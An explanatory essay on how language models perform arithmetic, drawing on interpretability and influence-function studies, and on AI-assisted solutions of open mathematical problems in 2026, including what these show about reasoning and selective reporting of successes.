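*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examined how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. Llama adds 8 and 6 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It uses the same neurons for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. A network trained only on months might instead learn a circle with 12 positions, like the circles in Nanda's network.

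To show this, the researchers copied part of the model's internal state from the August question into an unrelated sum, and the model answered 14. When they did the same with months questions the model had got wrong, the copied state produced the correct sum in 63% of tests, such as 30 for twenty months after October. In those cases the model could add but had failed to convert the sum into a month, which its score on the months test would not have shown.

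In one layer, 28 neurons do most of the adding. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, whereas switching off all the other neurons of that type in the layer reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups, each of which computes the remainder when the sum is divided by a number such as 2, 5, 10 or 100. For 6 + 8, the remainders for 2, 5 and 10 are 0, 4 and 4. Goodfire, the company behind the study, suggests in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* why the model needs the groups for small numbers. The numbers 16, 17 and 18 are close together on a circle of 100 and easy to confuse, but a circle of two separates odd from even. To change the model's answers by adjusting the circles, the researchers had to enlarge them to many times their natural size, and Goodfire accepts that the explanation is incomplete.

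Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* also proposes that three mid-sized language models add by a form of rotation. Nikankin's group consider such periodic patterns only part of the mechanism. The two accounts overlap, since a neuron that responds to even sums could count as one of a bag of heuristics or as part of a rotation method. Knowing which problems the parts can handle together is more useful for predicting how far the model will generalise than deciding which account describes them.

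### Why partial rules can generalise widely

Claude's last-digit path needs only 100 entries, one for each pair of digits, but helps with all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. The model can therefore combine rules it has learned to solve sums it has never seen. The astronomical table and the journal citation show that a rule can also work in very different subjects.

The same analysis suggests where such rules would fail. Claude's two paths give the right answer only if the size estimate is within 5 of the true sum. If the estimate can be wrong by 3%, the error is at most 3 for a sum near 95, which is close enough, but it can reach 28 for a sum near 950. A model with only these two paths would start to make mistakes on larger numbers, though its wrong answers would still end in the right digit. Carrying, by contrast, works for numbers of any length. A set of heuristics may thus generalise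 well to new subjects and badly to longer numbers, so whether one of its rules counts as a shortcut depends on where it is used.

A general mechanism is also useful only if the model applies it. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters the same sums in digits and in words. For each format, they identified the 1% of units that contributed most to the model's answers. The last column is calculated from their average measure of the overlap between these two sets of units.

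| Format | Median accuracy | Important units shared with the digit format |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – |
| English words | 36.4% | about 25% |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | about 14% |
| Italian words | 6.8% | about 13% |

Models with more overlap tended to be more accurate on English sums, with a correlation of 0.75. The correlation for Italian was 0.47, which could be chance with only 13 models. On individual problems, a model almost always failed if it hardly used its digit circuit, but using the circuit didn't guarantee success, so the measure predicts failures better than successes. The model's uncertainty about its next token, which is easier to calculate, predicted the results about as well in English and better in the other two languages. Overlap also helps explain the failures, since low overlap indicates that the model has a working method for sums and isn't applying it.

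### Which training documents influence an answer

Researchers can also work out which training documents an answer depends on. Retraining a large model without each document, as in the experiments on counterfactual memorisation, would be too expensive, so they estimate the effect with an influence function:

influence = −gₐᵀ H⁻¹ gₓ

Here gₓ describes how the loss on the document changes with each parameter, gₐ does the same for the log-probability of the answer, and H describes the curvature of the training loss. Influence is positive if giving the document more weight in training would make the answer more likely.

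In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They gave each model 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, and ranked five million pretraining documents by their influence on each response. They then searched the 500 most influential documents for the answers.

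| Questions whose answer appeared in the top 500 documents | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical | 7.4% | 0% |

For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found documents in the sample containing answers to individual steps, but these documents were not among the most influential. The models drew instead on documents about methods. A document that influenced the answer to one question about the slope of a line tended to influence answers to others with different numbers. For all 20 slope questions in the larger model, and 16 in the smaller one, the 100 most influential documents included some that gave the procedure as code or as a formula, (y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁).

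This is good evidence that the models weren't answering these questions by retrieving stored solutions. It doesn't show that the methods work on unusual problems, because Ruis and colleagues chose types of question that the models already answered correctly at least 80% of the time. The five million documents were also a small sample of the training data, so the models could have relied on rare documents that the sample missed. The researchers think this unlikely for such simple arithmetic, and the influential documents were clearly relevant. They did not examine the fine-tuning documents.

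### Predicting orbits without the law of gravitation

A model can also learn a procedure that works for its training task without acquiring the knowledge people hoped it would. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a Transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a star. On new solar systems, its predictions of the planets' positions explained more than 99.99% of the variation.

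The researchers then fine-tuned the model to predict the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two bodies' masses and r is the distance between them. A program searched for the formula that best fitted the model's predictions, and it found a different one for each sample of solar systems. In one of these formulas, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which makes no physical sense. When the researchers gave a simpler model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

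The comparison is fairer than it looks. The Transformer could not have learned a planet's mass from the positions, because mass hardly affects the planet's path in these simulations. But the researchers included two force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data. Only the distance changes within a system, so a model that had learned the law could have calculated the other forces from those two values.

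The model could predict positions without calculating forces. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and a model can predict a path by continuing the curve. Vafa's group found something similar in models trained on the board game Othello. When they fine-tuned these models to reconstruct the board, the reconstructed board was often wrong but still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one, so the models had kept the information they needed to predict the next move.

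The failure with gravitation came partly from the training setup. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Kepler to Newton* that Vafa's model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, so at first it had no information about which positions were close together. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could not calculate the force. Liu's group instead used continuous coordinates and added noise to the earlier positions during training to make the model robust to its own small errors. Given a long history of positions, their model learned to fit ellipses, but when restricted to the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of the force.

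A short history favours the second method because, over a small time step Δt, Newton's laws give the next position from the last two:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The researchers knew which law they were looking for when they chose these settings, and their simulated planets all orbited the same star, which made the task easier. Still, the results show that Transformers can learn either method, and that the training setup affects which one they learn.

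### What each method can establish

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Working out a small network's full computation | The procedure for one task | Whether larger models use the same procedure |
| Switching off or replacing parts | That the answer depends on those parts | What the remaining parts contribute |
| Tracing features in a replacement model | A likely path to a particular answer, which interventions can confirm | How often the model uses that path |
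| Comparing circuits between formats | Whether the model uses the same parts for both | What those parts compute |
| Estimating the influence of documents | What kind of training text an answer depends on | The effect of documents outside the sample |
| Fine-tuning on a related task | Whether the model readily applies what it learned to that task | Whether it lacks the knowledge or fine-tuning failed to draw on it |

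All but the first of these methods have produced results on models with at least 100 million parameters, but none of the models in these studies is close to the leading models of late 2026. Most of the methods also require access to a model's parameters or training data, which the leading companies generally keep private. To judge how well those companies' best models reason, outsiders still have to rely mainly on which problems the models solve.

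## Using solutions to open problems as evidence

A model that solves an open problem can't have memorised the answer, unless someone had already published a solution that nobody noticed. Even a private benchmark such as FrontierMath gives a weaker guarantee, because somebody knows its answers and could leak them. AI models solved many open problems in 2026, and for three of them mathematicians have described in some detail what was new and what came from earlier work.

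### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with a spacing of 1, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at that distance. With a spacing of 1/5 it has 12, because 25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². By choosing such spacings well, Erdős made the number of pairs grow slightly faster than n. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that for any fixed δ above zero, the number of pairs would be below n to the power 1 + δ once n was large enough.

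In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased general-purpose model had disproved this conjecture. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that the number of pairs at distance one can grow at least as fast as n to the power 1.014. At that rate, a million times as many points gives each point, on average, only about 1.2 times as many neighbours at distance one, but the number of pairs still eventually exceeds the number in Erdős's grids.

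The points of Erdős's grid correspond to the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with richer number systems, which form grids in many dimensions, and projected the grids onto the plane. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, discuss why people had missed this. Sawin calculated that the natural step, choosing one richer system and letting the grid grow, only gives Erdős's result again, whichever system one chooses. It therefore gives no hint that changing the system would help. The model instead kept the range of the grid fixed and moved to ever larger systems. Jacob Tsimerman, who had briefly looked for a counterexample, had thought of using larger systems but found the idea "very scary", because such calculations take a long time and often fail.

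The proof used existing tools. Number theorists already knew that suitable number systems exist, and another step resembles an argument by Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh. Combining these tools and applying them to distances in the plane was new.

OpenAI ran the model on a collection of Erdős's problems without targeting this one. The model produced the mathematics in one go, and people then improved the presentation with OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Nine outside mathematicians checked the argument and wrote a shorter version. In later tests, the model solved the problem about half the time when given the most computing power, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths*. GPT-5.5, which was already publicly available, also solved it when a mathematician gave it a small hint.

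### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map takes a list of numbers and returns a new list of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volume near each point. If the determinant is never zero, two points that are close enough together can't land on the same spot. The Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, was that if the determinant is a non-zero constant, another polynomial map can undo the first. No map can undo one that sends two different points, however far apart, to the same spot.

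On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample found with the AI model Claude Fable 5. With u = 1 + xy, it sends (x, y, z) to

- u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this by hand. Finding such a map by brute force is much harder, as Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new. For three polynomials of this degree, about 1,300 coefficients of the determinant must be zero, and each polynomial has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

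Tao's explanation of why it works starts with school algebra. The cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) splits into a linear factor and a quadratic one in three ways, so multiplying the two factors sends three different pairs to the same cubic. But if the factors in a pair share no root, changing them slightly moves their roots only slightly, so one can still tell which root belongs to the linear factor. Multiplication is therefore reversible near each such pair, but not overall. Surprisingly, a suitable three-dimensional slice of these pairs has the same structure as ordinary three-dimensional space, and Tao has no fully satisfying geometric reason for this.

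People and AI models both contributed to the explanations that followed. One appeared within a day and was found using AI, according to *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026). *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) extended the construction to every higher dimension. The two-dimensional case is still open.

Less is known about the search. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the result with Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof. They note that the announcement credited another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question and Claude with work leading to the map. Arno van den Essen had worked on the conjecture since 1985, and it was "not at all clear" to him how Alpöge had found the example. Van den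 Essen (2026), in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, then showed that elementary mathematics is enough to find one. The counterexample was therefore new but could be reached with known mathematics. Without a record of the search, we can't tell how much Alpöge steered it or how many attempts failed.

### The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture

Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis wanted to know whether a quantum computer could answer a yes-or-no question about a long random string of bits by reading exponentially fewer bits than an ordinary computer. After T reads, a quantum computer's probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial in the bits, with a degree of at most 2T. An ordinary computer can estimate this probability by reading the most influential bit, then the next most influential, until little uncertainty remains. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that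 there is always a bit with enough influence for this to take few reads.

The influence of a bit is the average squared change in the polynomial when the bit flips. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives the example 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃. Flipping x₄ always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25, and no other bit's influence exceeds 0.02. Under the conjecture, the largest influence is at least a minimum that depends on the polynomial's degree and variance but not on the number of bits.

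Physical Superintelligence (PSI), a startup, ran an unreleased Anthropic model in a research harness it had built. The system produced a complete proof on the third day, and the proof checker Lean accepted it. PSI lists several earlier mathematicians whose ideas the proof builds on. Four researchers who had proved a special case in August studied the full proof and found that it "draws on and extends several lines of work", combined "in a rather magical way".

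Aaronson (2026) writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that he doesn't know how much the harness contributed. He thinks people would very likely have proved the conjecture within some years. A three-day run can include many failed attempts, and one successful run doesn't establish a success rate.

### New answers and new methods

All three answers were new, but the methods drew heavily on existing mathematics. Human mathematicians also recombine known methods, so a critic who says the models weren't reasoning because they only recombined what they had read would have to say the same of a lot of published mathematics. Arul Shankar, who studied the model's written reasoning on unit distances, called the result "a very 'human' proof", though an extremely ingenious one. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the right group of experts would have found the counterexample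 if they had spent as long looking for it as they spent studying the model's solution.

That is a good reply to the claim that recombination is mere recall. It doesn't tell us how difficult a recombination the models can manage. Timothy Gowers suggests measuring this by the shortest hint that would let an expert reconstruct the proof. An expert without a hint of k bits could try all 2ᵏ possible ones, so the difficulty is roughly

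2ᵏ + t

where t is the time needed to complete the proof with the right hint. Trying every 10-bit hint takes 1,024 attempts, while trying every 30-bit hint takes about a billion. For unit distances, the hints might include looking for a counterexample and trying ever larger number systems. Gowers guesses that the full list is fairly short, and that a well-known human proof about a related problem would need a much longer one, though he admits to "speculating wildly". A patient model with a broad knowledge of mathematics could solve many problems with short hints without producing a major new idea.

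Gowers had at first thought the model had proved Erdős's conjecture. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample, since he could imagine a computer finding one by trying many things and getting lucky. But he also expected AI to solve problems that were harder to explain away soon, and by the autumn it had. The Aaronson-Ambainis result is a proof. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released two more proofs on the same day, both of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. Aaronson (2026) notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that researchers had regarded proving VP ≠ VNP as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s.

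The best expert testimony that AI has invented a new method concerns the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. OpenAI released a proof of it in October, among 372 results. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, as writing that it "invents a completely new bizarre code". This was her impression on the first evening. She also found the paper horribly written and thought a more natural proof might exist. By contrast, Quanta Magazine reports that two teams that used AI on the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow relied heavily on a strategy by two human mathematicians.

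It is too early to classify the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge released the proof, found with Claude, on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026) in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. By his own account, Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The proof is correct,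 but experts need a readable account of its main ideas before they can judge how new those ideas are.

### Successes and the attempts behind them

Daniel Litt, another of the nine mathematicians, points out that the best independent AI mathematics has come from running models on whole lists of problems, of which they solve some. If a model has a 1% chance of solving each of 500 problems, it will solve five on average, and the chance that it solves at least one is over 99%. Someone who heard only about the successes could greatly overestimate its reliability.

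Selection matters less for judging whether the model can reason at all. Random guessing gets many multiple-choice questions right but has practically no chance of producing a long, valid proof. One correct proof is therefore good evidence that a model can reason its way to such a result, even if it failed on a hundred other problems. We need to know about the failures to estimate how often the model succeeds and how much it relied on people or proof checkers to pick out the valid proof. Wood warns that it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one.

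OpenAI measured the 50% success rate on the unit distance conjecture after the model had already solved it, so the rate doesn't show how often the model would solve the other problems in the collection. Some failures may never become public. Aaronson was surprised that his conjecture was missing from OpenAI's October release and assumed that the company had tried it.

A few reports of AI attempts at research problems include the failures. Mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves solutions by rewriting code, on 67 problems. It improved slightly on the best known result for 23, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). In February OpenAI ran a model on all ten problems in First Proof, a set of research problems that their authors had already solved, and published its attempts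 in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). Because other people had chosen the problems, OpenAI could not pick ones that suited its model.

Anthropic also published a failure in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). A staff member had asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude didn't, but it raised the proven minimum share of the zeta function's relevant zeros that satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. We may know about this failure only because it came with a success. It was also a poor guide to later results, since the full proof followed about three months later.

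### Fields with less to read

Mathematics suits language models unusually well because they can learn from a huge literature and programs can check many of the answers, which lets developers use reinforcement learning on a very large scale. Success in mathematics therefore may not carry over to subjects without these advantages. In experiments with smaller models, transfer from mathematics to other domains was uneven.

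Comparing fields within mathematics could show how much AI models' success depends on the existing literature. Litt works in algebraic and arithmetic geometry, which have so few researchers that arguably every problem has had too little attention. Models should do well on such neglected problems if their main strength is patience, but worse than in busier fields if they need a dense literature to draw on. In May Litt reported that AI had so far had minimal impact on his area, though he expected this to change soon. He also thinks that well-known problems can rarely be solved by a clever argument without new theory, so a low success rate could reflect the type of problem. A fair comparison would need problems of similar difficulty from both kinds of field.

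Researchers could also separate the effect of a large literature from that of easy checking. They could define a new mathematical structure that nobody has written about and ask models to prove theorems about it in Lean. Success would be hard to attribute to extensive writing on the topic, though the models could still use general methods from the rest of mathematics. To test the effect of a large literature without easy checking, researchers could use questions from history, where much has been written but no program can check an argument.

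For any of these tests, developers would need to fix the list of problems, the number of runs and the computing budget in advance, then publish every attempt, every human hint and every false proof that the model presented as correct. Problems with solutions that their authors have not yet published would be especially useful, because the authors could write down, before seeing the model's attempts, the hints they think an expert would need. Hindsight can distort judgements made afterwards, since, as Tsimerman remarks, it is always tempting to look at a finished proof and call it obvious.
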